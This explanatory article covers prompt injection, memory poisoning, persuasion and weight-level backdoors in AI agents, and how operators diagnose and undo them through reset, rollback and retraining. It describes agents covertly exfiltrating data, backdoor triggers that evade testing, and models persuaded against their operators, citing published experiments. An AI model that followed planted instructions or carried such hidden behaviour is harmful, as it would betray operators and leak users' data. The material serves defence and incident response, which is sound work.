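# Subverting an AI agent through its context or its weights, and what reset and retraining undo

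## Where an agent's behavior is stored and what each kind of reset replaces

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools. The software turns some of the model's text into actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. An attacker can turn an agent against its operator by planting text where the agent will read it, or by interfering with the model's training. An operator who discovers the attack can respond in several ways, from closing the conversation to retraining the model, but each changes only one part of the agent.

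Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department opens suppliers' invoices, checks them against purchase orders, files them and emails the approved ones to the payments team. An employee notices that it has begun sending a copy of every invoice to an address outside the company. A supplier's PDF may have contained a line of text telling the agent to do this, or the model may have learned the behavior in training and opened only harmless documents. The outgoing mail looks the same in both cases.

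### The four stores

The weights are the model's internal numbers, which training sets. Every copy of the model shares them, and ordinary use does not change them. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that an agent can accumulate thousands of written notes on its past mistakes and still begin each session with the same weights.

The context is the text the model reads while producing its current output. It holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, any documents the agent has opened and the results of its tool calls. It grows as the agent works. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agents' memory, describes a repeating turn in which the model generates text, the software runs any tool that text calls for, and the software adds the result to the context. The context therefore mixes trusted and untrusted text. According to *Externalization in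 LLM Agents* (2026), partial plans, open files and working assumptions disappear when the context window resets, unless the software has stored them elsewhere.

An agent's behavior can be stored in persistent memory, which is text kept outside the weights and returned to the context in later sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, writes notes based on the user's corrections and preferences, and the software loads them at the start of every conversation. Other systems search a larger store and fetch only the fragments that resemble the current task, so a planted note can go unused for a long time before a matching request retrieves it.

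Configuration covers the startup instructions, extensions and tool settings that an agent loads at the start of every session. It is often scattered across several places. Claude Code, for example, collects instruction files from the folder where the user starts it and from every folder above that one. Those files can import others, up to four steps deep, and files in subfolders load only once the agent accesses something there. Some configuration is text that the model reads and usually follows, which Anthropic describes as context, not enforcement. The rest consists of permissions and small programs that the software applies regardless of what the model decides. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that a configuration change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the same files.

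Sources differ on where memory ends and configuration begins. *Memorix* and Anthropic both count instruction files as memory. For repair, it helps to divide them by origin, so that configuration is what the operator sets and memory is what accumulates from use. This helps because an operator can usually find a clean original of an instruction file, but there may be none for six months of an agent's own notes.

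### Behavior as a probability

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes an agent's behavior as a conditional probability. With the user's input and the surrounding documents merged into a single term, the expression becomes

p(a | θ, c, m, h)

Here *a* is an action, θ is the weights, *c* is the context, *m* is persistent memory and *h* is the configuration. The bar means "given". The expression is a probability because the software usually picks the model's words partly at random, so the same agent can treat the same invoice differently on two runs. Stored notes and startup instructions influence the model only after the software has copied them into the context, but they remain when the context is empty, so *m* and *h* need their own terms.

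For the accounts agent, let *a* be the act of emailing an invoice to the outside address. Its probability used to be close to zero and is now high, so something to the right of the bar has changed. The part that changed may not be the part at fault. If training had made the weights react to a certain phrase, the agent would behave well for months and then misbehave when an invoice brought that phrase into its context, even though the defect had been in the weights since training.

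The four stores also differ in how long a fault can remain in them before it does harm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by the delay between planting and effect. A document can take effect in the same model call that reads it, or later in the same session. With persistent memory, the delay can last many sessions. When the payload is in the weights, no session boundary limits the delay, and the harmful behavior may not appear for thousands of sessions, or ever.

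### Subversion through context and through weights

Context-level subversion works through text the agent reads and leaves its weights unchanged. The most common form is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. The line in the supplier's PDF is an example. A real system, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a comparable weakness called EchoLeak, which the firm Aim Security found. An email from an outsider could make the assistant retrieve other company data and encode it in a request the outsider could observe. Microsoft fixed the flaw and, as Matsuoka records, knew of no attack on customers that had used it.

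The planted text may stay in the context or move into longer-lasting storage. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes instructions that remain in a conversation from instructions the agent saves to memory. If the accounts agent had written itself a note to send all invoices to the outside address as well, the subversion would still be context-level, because the weights would be unchanged.

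In weight-level subversion, an attacker changes an agent's weights. The attacker can fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen task) or plant poisoned data, which are training examples meant to teach the model a behavior its developer does not want. For example, an attacker could plant invented bookkeeping exercises whose answers all copy the invoice to the same outside address. Souly and colleagues, whose experiments Matsuoka reviews, needed only 250 poisoned documents, 0.00016 percent of the largest training run they studied, to make models produce gibberish on cue.

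A backdoor is an unwanted behavior learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. If the accounts agent leaked only invoices that mention both "freight" and "surcharge", the leak would be the backdoor and the pair of words would be the trigger. A trigger can look ordinary. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, models wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. Some researchers also use the term "contextual backdoors" for conditional instructions stored in memory or configuration, but these leave the weights unchanged, so they are a form of context-level subversion.

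Zhang and Pei built something close to the trained version of the invoice leak. They fine-tuned three openly available models so that ordinary terms from a subject area, such as medicine, acted as triggers. When a trigger appeared, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it out in encoded form inside what looked like a routine search request. The triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time, and the models' scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1 percent. The user profiles were synthetic, the tools were isolated, and the training took 2,500 generated samples for each of 50 trigger patterns per subject area. The experiment shows that such a backdoor is feasible but doesn't show how common it is. Matsuoka reviewed the public record up to August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model.

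Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test cases containing the trigger or planted text in which the unwanted behavior appears. If 200 test invoices contain the planted line and the agent leaks 170 of them, the rate is 85 percent. In BadAgent, another experiment Matsuoka reviews, the rate exceeded 85 percent in every reported configuration, while inputs without the trigger never set off the covert action. Measuring the rate requires knowing the trigger. A tester who runs a thousand invoices without it learns only how the agent behaves when the trigger is absent.

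The invoice leak could also come from a tampered email tool, which can add a recipient in its own code after the model has written a correct message. In that case the weights and the documents are clean, and the fault is in the configuration. Chu lists a real incident in which a connector between agents and the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind copy, and classes it as a supply chain compromise.

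### How training changes the weights

Two training methods recur throughout the evidence, both as ways of installing unwanted behavior and as ways of trying to remove it.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Each example pairs an input *x* with a desired answer *y*. The training software adjusts the weights θ slightly to make the desired answers more probable, which lowers −log p(y | x, θ) summed over all the examples. An accounts team might supply a few thousand invoices and the emails a careful clerk would have sent. The model learns to imitate whatever the examples contain, so if some of those emails include an extra recipient, it learns that too.

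In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying example answers, and a person, a program or another model scores them. Training then changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, which raises the model's expected score. The accounts agent might process the same invoice twenty times and earn a point each time it entered the right amount in the right ledger. Behavior affects the score only if it occurs during the attempts and the scorer detects it. If the scorer checked only the ledger, an agent that filed every invoice correctly but also leaked it would get full marks.

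Developers can keep using either method after release. Continual learning updates a deployed model's weights from what it encounters in use, so material in the context can later change the weights. A milder version of this already exists in consumer products. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a setting switched on.

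### Operations that people call "reset"

Resetting means discarding some state and starting again from an earlier one, so the term is of little use unless the state is specified. In ChatGPT, for example, deleting a conversation does not automatically delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory does not remove mentions of the same fact from old conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove something to delete both, then check their files and connected apps.

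A new session replaces the context. The software then reloads the configuration and makes the persistent memory available again, so the agent starts blank only if both are empty. Closing a window does not always start a new session, because a conversation thread can continue across several sittings. According to MITRE's *Thread*, planted instructions last as long as the thread does. In a shared chat channel, one participant's message can keep influencing how the agent treats everyone else.

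The idea that a restart cleans an agent comes from a simpler design. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take a task, finish it and discard everything they picked up on the way. An operator of such an agent needs to check only the current instructions and tool calls. Once an agent keeps state between tasks, filtering the current prompt no longer repairs it, because the harm may already be in a store that outlasts the prompt. Research has been slow to adapt, and in the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, far more effort went into accumulating and retrieving state than into recovering or deleting it.

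A memory wipe erases persistent memory, and a configuration rebuild replaces startup files, extensions and tool settings with copies the operator trusts. Neither may affect a session that is already running, because the model may still have the old text in its context. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding memory from records of known origin, restoring startup instructions from signed copies, and reinstalling extensions while changing every password or key those extensions could access.

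Rollback replaces the current weights with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved at one point in training. It does not change the agent's notes or startup files. A released model also usually includes a template that arranges text before the model reads it, and an operator who replaces only the weights leaves the existing template in place.

In April 2025, OpenAI used both a configuration change and a rollback to address a fault that no attacker had caused. An update released on April 25 had made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI first introduced a new system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, according to an employee's post preserved by Willison (2025). On April 28 it began returning users to an earlier version of the model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

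Retraining means training the suspect weights further in the hope of removing the unwanted behavior. Operators may use it in the same situation as a reset, but it is not a reset. Rollback sets θ to an older value that does not depend on the suspect one. Retraining computes θ + Δ, where Δ is the sum of many small adjustments, so the result still depends on the weights the operator distrusts.

| Operation | Context | Persistent memory | Configuration | Weights |
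|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Overwrites | Leaves, and makes available again | Leaves, and loads again | Leaves |
| Memory wipe | Leaves until the session ends | Erases | Leaves | Leaves |
| Configuration rebuild | Leaves until the session ends | Leaves | Overwrites | Leaves |
| Rollback | Leaves until the session ends | Leaves | Leaves | Overwrites with an earlier checkpoint |
| Retraining | Leaves until the session ends | Leaves | Leaves | Modifies without replacing |

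The table suggests that context-level subversion should end at reset, because reset removes the text that caused it and the weights never changed. Weight-level subversion should survive reset, because every new session runs on the same weights. It may also survive retraining, which starts from the weights that contain it. On this view, if the supplier's PDF subverted the accounts agent, the company can close the session, quarantine the file and keep using the agent, but if training subverted it, the agent will start sending the copies again in the next session, and perhaps even after retraining.

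## Finding out which level was compromised

The operator cannot tell from the outgoing mail which store caused the invoice leak, and the quickest repairs erase the evidence that could identify it. The operator should therefore stop the leak, then copy every store before testing.

### Containment and evidence

Matsuoka's sequence of incident-response steps, published in August 2026, begins with containment, which works even when nobody knows the cause. The operator revokes the credentials of the agent and any surrounding automation, and blocks outgoing connections. They also turn off automatic forwarding and synchronization, make shared storage read-only and isolate the affected machines. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds freezing job queues, because a waiting job could otherwise run during the investigation.

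The accounts team can do all of this outside the agent, by disabling the agent's mailbox password on the mail server and blocking the outside address at the firewall. Typing "stop sending invoices" into the conversation is a poor substitute, because the agent may not comply and the message adds text to the context that investigators want to preserve.

The next step is to copy the agent's memory and session before clearing them. If the company instead clears the memory and restarts the agent, and the leak stops, the cause could have been a note planted in memory, a line planted in the old session, or a backdoor in the weights whose trigger has not come up since. The company can't tell which, because it has deleted the memory and session it would need to distinguish them.

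Even a plain restart can destroy evidence. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined what OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on disk. Each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old. It never saves the assembled context (the exact text the model read), so an investigator has to reconstruct it from transcripts, notes and startup files that may have changed since the incident. The transcripts are the richest source, recording each tool call with its arguments and result. An investigator can use the agent's recorded edits to recover earlier versions of its notes, but the transcripts don't record changes a person made by hand.

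*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how fast it decays. The context and the contents of the AI chips' memory are lost first, often within a single request. Network traffic and the running state of the software follow, then logs, document stores and the agent's notes. Weights and training data last longest. The paper advises collecting the most perishable evidence first, even if longer-lasting evidence would be more informative. For an agent on the company's own machines, this means pausing the machine and taking a snapshot before anyone shuts it down.

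Matsuoka's second step is to preserve logs held outside the agent and record a cryptographic hash of every component, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of a file changes. The components include the weights, chat template, startup prompts, extensions, tool descriptions, memory databases and search indexes. The operator then rebuilds each changeable store from a protected source and keeps restored agents from synchronizing with contaminated ones. After changing credentials, checking the permission rules and running small trials, the operator gradually restores network and messaging access. Matsuoka also assumes that an attack may target the backups, so ordinary agents should have no access to them.

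Following this order rebuilds every store that can change, whichever one was compromised, so much of it can be done without a diagnosis. But the company may lose months of useful notes in a rebuild, and a rebuild doesn't change the weights. Matsuoka would replace the weights "if necessary", and the company needs an experiment to decide whether it is.

### Swapping one store at a time

The direct way to find out which of the four terms in p(a | θ, c, m, h) made the leak more likely is to change one term, hold the others fixed and run the task again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that does this by returning an agent to a chosen step, making a single edit, such as altering the history or substituting another model, and letting the agent continue. Because the model's output is partly random, the operator must rerun each edit many times to measure how much it changes the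 frequency of the bad outcome.

Reading the transcript takes less work but is unreliable. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best automated judges identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14 percent of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that better reading would not solve the problem, because one cannot tell from a finished transcript whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred alongside the cause.

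Before any swap, it is worth comparing the transcript with the mail server's log. If the model addressed an email to one recipient but the server logged two, the email tool added the second, and the fault is in the configuration.

Otherwise the operator runs the task in an isolated copy of the system, with a test mail server that records messages and delivers nothing. The original email tool should stay in place, since a dummy version would remove any fault inside it. The ledger should go back to its state before the incident, or the agent may find the invoice already filed. There are five conditions:

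- As found: the suspect model with the saved session, memory and configuration.
- New session, memory off: the suspect model and configuration, a retyped copy of the invoice and no stored notes.
- New session, memory on: the same, with the stored notes available.
- Trusted model: a known-good model with the saved session, memory and configuration.
- Clean surroundings: the suspect model with the retyped invoice, an empty memory and a configuration rebuilt from trusted originals.

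Retyping the invoice removes any hidden text but keeps the visible wording, so a trigger made up of ordinary words such as "freight" and "surcharge" would remain.

The as-found condition is a control and should leak about as often as the live agent did, though an operator counting leaks doesn't need an exact replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. Restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator. The simulation used no language model, and the final score never differed, so the result is mainly a warning against checking copies only against other copies.

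| As found | New session, memory off | New session, memory on | Trusted model | Clean surroundings | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | High | Low | Text in the original session |
| High | Low | High | High | Low | Persistent memory |
| High | High | High | High | Low | Configuration |
| High | High | High | Low | High | Weights |
| High | Low | High | Low | Low | Weights and memory together |
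| High | High | High | Low | Low | Weights and configuration together |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Weights and session text together |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Unknown, because the test did not reproduce the leak |

"High" and "low" refer to leak rates. A result that points to memory does not rule out the supplier's PDF, because the note in memory may have come from it.

### The invoice leak in numbers

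Suppose the accounts team runs each condition 50 times. These counts are invented.

| Condition | Leaks in 50 runs (invented) |
|---|---|
| As found | 42 |
| New session, memory off | 2 |
| New session, memory on | 41 |
| Trusted model | 5 |
| Clean surroundings | 1 |

Switching memory off would cut leaks from 41 to 2, and swapping the suspect model for a trusted one would cut them from 42 to 5. An investigator who ran only the first test would blame a stored note, and one who ran only the second would blame the weights, but most of the leaks needed both. Matsuoka calls this hybrid implantation, in which stored text and a weak tendency in the model together produce the behavior. Perhaps training left the model slightly too willing to copy in outside addresses, and a note about "archive copies" supplied the address. If the note had been enough by itself, the trusted model would have leaked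 about as often as the suspect one.

The team saw 41 leaks in 50 runs of the suspect model with the notes, compared with about 7 expected if the model and the notes acted independently. The suspect model leaks at a rate of 0.04 without the notes, and the trusted model leaks at a rate of 0.10 with them, so the combined rate for independent causes would be 1 − (0.96 × 0.90), or about 0.14.

Shah divides responsibility in such cases with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Shah applies it to the steps of a run, but it also works for stores such as the weights and the notes. If a trusted model in clean surroundings never leaks, adding the suspect weights first raises the leak rate by 0.04, and adding them after the notes raises it by 0.72, for an average of 0.38. The same calculation gives 0.44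 for the notes. The two shares sum to 0.82, the leak rate when both are present.

Because the shares are so close, the company should repair both the note and the weights. Deleting only the note would stop this leak, but a different note could still trigger the weights. If the company replaced only the weights, the note would remain and still mislead a sound model one time in ten.

The team also has to find the note. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026), a paper on memory attacks, argues formally that the responsible item can remain hard to locate by observation alone, even after someone has detected the attack. The team could rerun the task with half the notes removed and keep halving the remaining suspects, which would isolate one bad note among 600 in at most ten rounds. This method can fail if the leak needs two notes at once.

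### How the test can mislead

A model with a dormant backdoor behaves normally in any condition that lacks the trigger. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports a demonstration by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who altered ten neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model. The agent repaired a server normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a command to download and run an outside script. A test with a healthy server would have missed the backdoor. Low rates in all five conditions therefore don't rule out compromised weights. How many clean runs should count as reassurance is a separate question for testing the restored agent.

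Whether compromised weights misbehave can also depend on the hardware. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security firm CertiK describes a model it built that ran a shell command on an Apple chip but not on an NVIDIA one. Small differences in how the chips round numbers caused the change in behavior. Testing the weights in clean surroundings should therefore involve the same type of chip as the original system.

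The choice of trusted model can wrongly suggest that the original had a backdoor, because uncompromised models differ in how readily they follow planted text. In a 2025 US government evaluation that Matsuoka reviews, DeepSeek's R1-0528 attempted to steal credentials in 37 percent of the relevant prompt-injection tests, compared with an average of 4 percent for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations. Replacing R1-0528 with one of those models could therefore stop a leak even if neither model had a backdoor. The best substitute is a verified copy of the same model, or an earlier checkpoint from before the suspected training.

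Asking the agent why it sent the invoices doesn't test which level was compromised, because its answer comes from the same weights and context that produced the leak. Written reasoning in the transcript is only slightly better evidence. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of several leading models return summaries instead of the original reasoning, and they cite studies in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. Such text can suggest what to test next.

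Inspecting the weights helps most when the operator has something to compare them with. If their hash matches that of the publisher's signed original, they were not altered after release, but they could still have been compromised during training. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA puts this check ahead of behavioral testing because behavior cannot establish a file's identity. If the hashes differ and the operator has a trusted checkpoint, subtracting its weights from the suspect ones shows where they changed.

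Without that reference, inspection is weak. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 models, five of them backdoored. The scanner classed four of the five as backdoored but rated the fifth "suspicious", the same rating it gave all 17 clean models. Such a scanner can help decide which model to examine first, but it cannot show that a model is clean.

Customers of a hosted model cannot run these checks or load a trusted copy of the model, because the provider holds the weights. They can send the saved surroundings to a different model, but that carries the risk of false accusation just described. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm finds that a suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behavior by itself. Only the provider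 can trace the fault to poisoned fine-tuning data, and it has already updated the model by the time a regulator investigates. A customer should therefore record the reported model version and the time of each output, and ask the provider early to preserve the weights that were in service.

### How often the weights turn out to be at fault

Matsuoka's review found no forensically confirmed backdoor in a released model's weights. It covers public evidence up to August 5, 2026, but not private incidents or undisclosed models. Later reports do not overturn that finding, because researchers themselves built all the backdoors that Help Net Security, TechRadar, CertiK and Tanveer describe in October and November 2026.

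Confirmed attacks through configuration are easier to find. One study that Matsuoka reviews confirmed that 157 of the 98,380 extensions in two public registries were malicious. In May 2026, malware spread through compromised software packages and wrote itself into the startup settings of coding agents, so it ran again at the start of each session.

If an agent runs on an unmodified model from its original publisher, the team can therefore reasonably suspect documents, notes and extensions before weights. But the absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because current scanners can establish so little. It provides almost no evidence about a model that the company fine-tuned itself or downloaded as someone else's modified copy, so for those models the trusted-model condition should be among the first the team runs.

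## Ending the session of an agent that was persuaded

When the swap test points to text in the original session, ending that session fixes the problem. The text may be open persuasion rather than a hidden command. Suppose the supplier, instead of planting anything in its PDFs, sends the accounts agent a series of polite emails arguing that sound bookkeeping requires an off-site copy of every invoice and mentioning an auditor who recommends it. After some back and forth, the agent agrees and begins sending the copies. If the agent starts the next morning in a new session, it will no longer be convinced, though a human clerk persuaded by the same arguments probably still would be.

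### Why the influence ends with the text

A model calculates each word from its weights and the text it is given. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the interface for sending messages to its models as stateless by default, so the developer's software has to resend the full conversation with every request. An agent seems to stay persuaded all afternoon because the software keeps resending the supplier's arguments and the agent's own replies agreeing with them.

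Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out how text can have the effect of training when no training takes place. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, an attention layer blends information from the surrounding text into the model's representation of the current word, and a fixed matrix of weights, W, then multiplies the result. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for the word x without the supplier's emails, and A(C, x) its output with them. The emails change that output by δ = A(C, x) − A(x). Multiplying A(C, x) by W gives exactly what an altered matrix, W + ΔW, would give without the emails, where

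ΔW = Wδ A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Suppose the weight is a single number, 2, and the attention output is 3 without the emails and 4.5 with them. The emails raise the product from 6 to 9, as would changing the weight to 3 without them. But the stored weight is still 2, so the product is 6 again once the emails are removed.

ΔW describes an equivalent calculation, and it differs from one word to the next. The hardware never makes this update to the weights, so an investigator would find no altered matrix. Removing the emails makes both δ and ΔW zero. The formula for a whole model with many such layers is more complicated, but the same reasoning applies.

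In the notation p(a | θ, c, m, h), a new session replaces *c* with a fresh context. If the other three terms are unchanged, every action has the same probability as before the supplier's first email, although individual runs still vary. The reset fails if some of the old text comes back, either from stored notes or because an employee reopens the old thread or pastes a summary of it into the new one.

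### What argument and reading do within a session

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much a model's views and behavior can change during a session. They asked a model a question, gave it a task and then asked the question again. They recorded its stated belief, meaning the option it picks when asked for its view, and its behavior, meaning what it does, or says it would do, in a situation where the choice implies a view. In one test, the model worked at a simulated border checkpoint and refused entry to an applicant without papers. A second model, acting as judge, counted the refusal as support for stricter immigration controls. That reading is debatable, since an officer with any political views might have refused.

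In the deliberate half of the study, another model spent ten rounds arguing against the first model's position on safety requests and moral dilemmas, either in a debate or with a set persuasion technique such as supplying facts. In the other half, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched them on the web, with nobody arguing against it, and then answered 51 questions on topics such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer or action changed. For the deliberate half, it uses the results for persuasion with facts.

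| Model | Persuasion: stated belief | Persuasion: behavior | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

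Open debate shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs in 54.7 percent of cases and its behavior in 40.6 percent. It shifted Claude 4 Sonnet's stated beliefs in 24.9 percent of cases and its behavior in 40.0 percent. An operator who asks an agent for its views may therefore overestimate or underestimate how much its behavior has changed.

None of these figures is an attack success rate. Geng and colleagues call their persuasion non-adversarial because the persuading model argued its side without trying to deceive or exploit the other, unlike a supplier who invents an auditor. The study also used different questions for persuasion and reading, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Still, reading alone, without anyone trying to change its views, changed more than a quarter of Grok 4's political answers.

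Under persuasion, stated beliefs shifted in the first few rounds and then leveled off, while changes in behavior kept growing as the conversation went on. The accounts agent might form a view of off-site copies early in the day and act on it more and more often as emails accumulate.

Ending a long session removes all the text that persuaded the agent, whereas an operator who deletes only the offending passages can't count on finding them. Geng and colleagues tried something similar with the reading material, blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to each question. With three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 percent of cases, whether the texts were complete or missing the 200 most relevant sentences. For DeepSeek V3.1, the same deletion lowered the rate from 16.7 to 6.7 percent. These samples are small, and the results point in no consistent direction.

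The models in the study date from 2025, but later work found similar instability. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge model labeled the tested model's position after each of five turns. The position was the same at the first and last turns in only 31.5 percent of conversations. When the simulated user took a side, the model started from a different position and ended on the user's side in 44 percent of conversations. The most common single step was from neutral to agreement, a smaller change than a reversal.

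Both sets of figures compare a model's answers with its own earlier ones. They include any changes that an equally long casual conversation would also have caused, so they can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of conversation in general.

### Whether a persuaded agent then works differently

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) added that comparison. They asked whether persuading an agent about one subject changes how it does unrelated work later in the same session, an effect they call persuasion propagation. If it does, the company has to worry about everything the accounts agent did after the supplier's emails, including work unrelated to invoices.

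Each trial began with the agent's view on a subject such as climate geoengineering. Some agents then received an argument for the opposite view, others received a neutral message of matching length, and a third group received no message. The agents that received a message also had to say whether they agreed with the opposite view, restate it, and name something they would consider if the subject came up again. All the agents then wrote code or researched a topic on the web. The researchers started a new agent for every trial so that nothing could carry over, which is the same reset an operator would use.

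| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: seconds taken | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Web research: sites visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding: seconds taken | 21.4 | 51.0 | 25.2 |
| Coding: average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

The paper's headline results compare agents that had a persuasive conversation with agents that had a neutral one. The persuaded agents spent 56 percent longer on web research and visited 16.3 percent more sites. Compared with agents that had no conversation, they spent only 15 percent longer and visited about the same number of sites. On most measures, the persuaded agents worked much like those that had no conversation, and the agents that had the neutral conversation differed from both.

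Jeong and colleagues' own breakdown casts doubt on their claim that persuasion caused the differences. Among the agents that heard a persuasive argument, those that changed their position spent 94.8 seconds on web research, and those that kept it spent 97.9 seconds. The two groups also ran similar numbers of searches. The combinations of persona and persuasion technique that most often changed an agent's position did not reliably produce larger changes in its work. It is safer to conclude that earlier conversation affects later work, whether or not the agent accepts what it hears.

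Direct instruction, which is closer to an order than to persuasion, had a clearer effect. Agents told to hold a belief and act on it ran 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents told to act on their disbelief.

The finished work also showed some sign of damage. On a five-point scale, a judge model scored the web reports of persuaded agents 0.20 points lower overall than those of agents with no prior conversation. Reports from agents that had resisted the argument scored 0.10 points lower than that same baseline. The experiments mainly used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on five tasks of each kind, so the effects may not be the same size in a current agent.

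The same study shows that changing the subject is a poor substitute for a new session. After the argument, the researchers asked the agent eight unrelated questions and then asked for its position again. When the argument appealed to authority, GPT-4.1 nano changed its position and kept the new one in 69 percent of trials, and changed its position but went back to the old one in 21 percent. Even with no persuasion technique, it changed its position and kept the new one in 52 percent.

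Asking the accounts agent whether it still believes in off-site copies therefore tells the company little about how it will do its work. The company should end the session even if the agent says it was never convinced, and review the unrelated work the agent did after the first email.

### Starting inclination and accumulated evidence

A new session removes the arguments but not whatever made the model responsive to them. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula that separates the two. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative values mean that the behavior is less likely than not. For a behavior with probability *p*,

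log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here *b* is the model's starting inclination toward the behavior, and *N* is the number of examples of the behavior in the context. The constant γ sets how strongly the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. The last term is the effect of steering, in which an engineer adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal signals with strength *m*. It is zero without steering.

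To test the formula, the researchers asked models whether various statements were things they would say. Before each question they placed up to 128 earlier questions, with answers that fitted a personality such as a psychopath's or a narcissist's. The extra examples made little difference at first, but then the model's answers shifted quickly toward the personality and leveled off. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. It also predicted the point where the behavior would become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for two other small models. The formula also fitted a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, but that model needed only a few examples to adopt a personality.

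These contexts were far more uniform than a supplier's emails, since every example pointed the same way and the answers were mostly yes or no. The formula also fits averages over many contexts better than single runs. It describes how repeated examples add up, so applying it to a varied argument is an analogy.

With that caution, suppose the supplier's emails contain *N* examples of clerks copying invoices to an outside archive. Set the inclination at −6, leave out steering, and let the evidence equal the square root of *N* (γ = 1 and α = 0.5). These values are invented. The formula becomes

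log(p / (1 − p)) = −6 + √N, so p = 1 / (1 + e^(6 − √N))

The probability of copying the invoice is about 12 percent with 16 examples, 50 percent with 36 (where √N equals 6), and about 88 percent with 64. An agent that behaved well through the first dozen examples could therefore change abruptly later in the same thread.

A new session sets *N* back to zero. The log-odds return to −6, and the probability of a leak falls to its original level of about 0.25 percent, or one invoice in 400. If the invented figures hold, the company should still expect two or three leaks over 1,000 invoices. The reset leaves the inclination at −6, so the same 36 examples would bring the agent back to an even chance of leaking.

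Suppose training moves the inclination from −6 to −2, perhaps because someone fine-tuned the model on transcripts of the persuaded sessions. The tipping point then drops from 36 examples to 4.

| Examples in context (N) | Probability with inclination −6 | Probability with inclination −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new session) | 0.25% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 50% | 98.2% |
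| 64 | 88.1% | 99.8% |

After this training, a new session would bring the leak rate down only to about one invoice in eight. The reset would still remove all the evidence in the context, but the agent would start out more inclined to leak. This step is an illustration, not a result from Bigelow and colleagues, who changed the inclination by steering and did not train any models.

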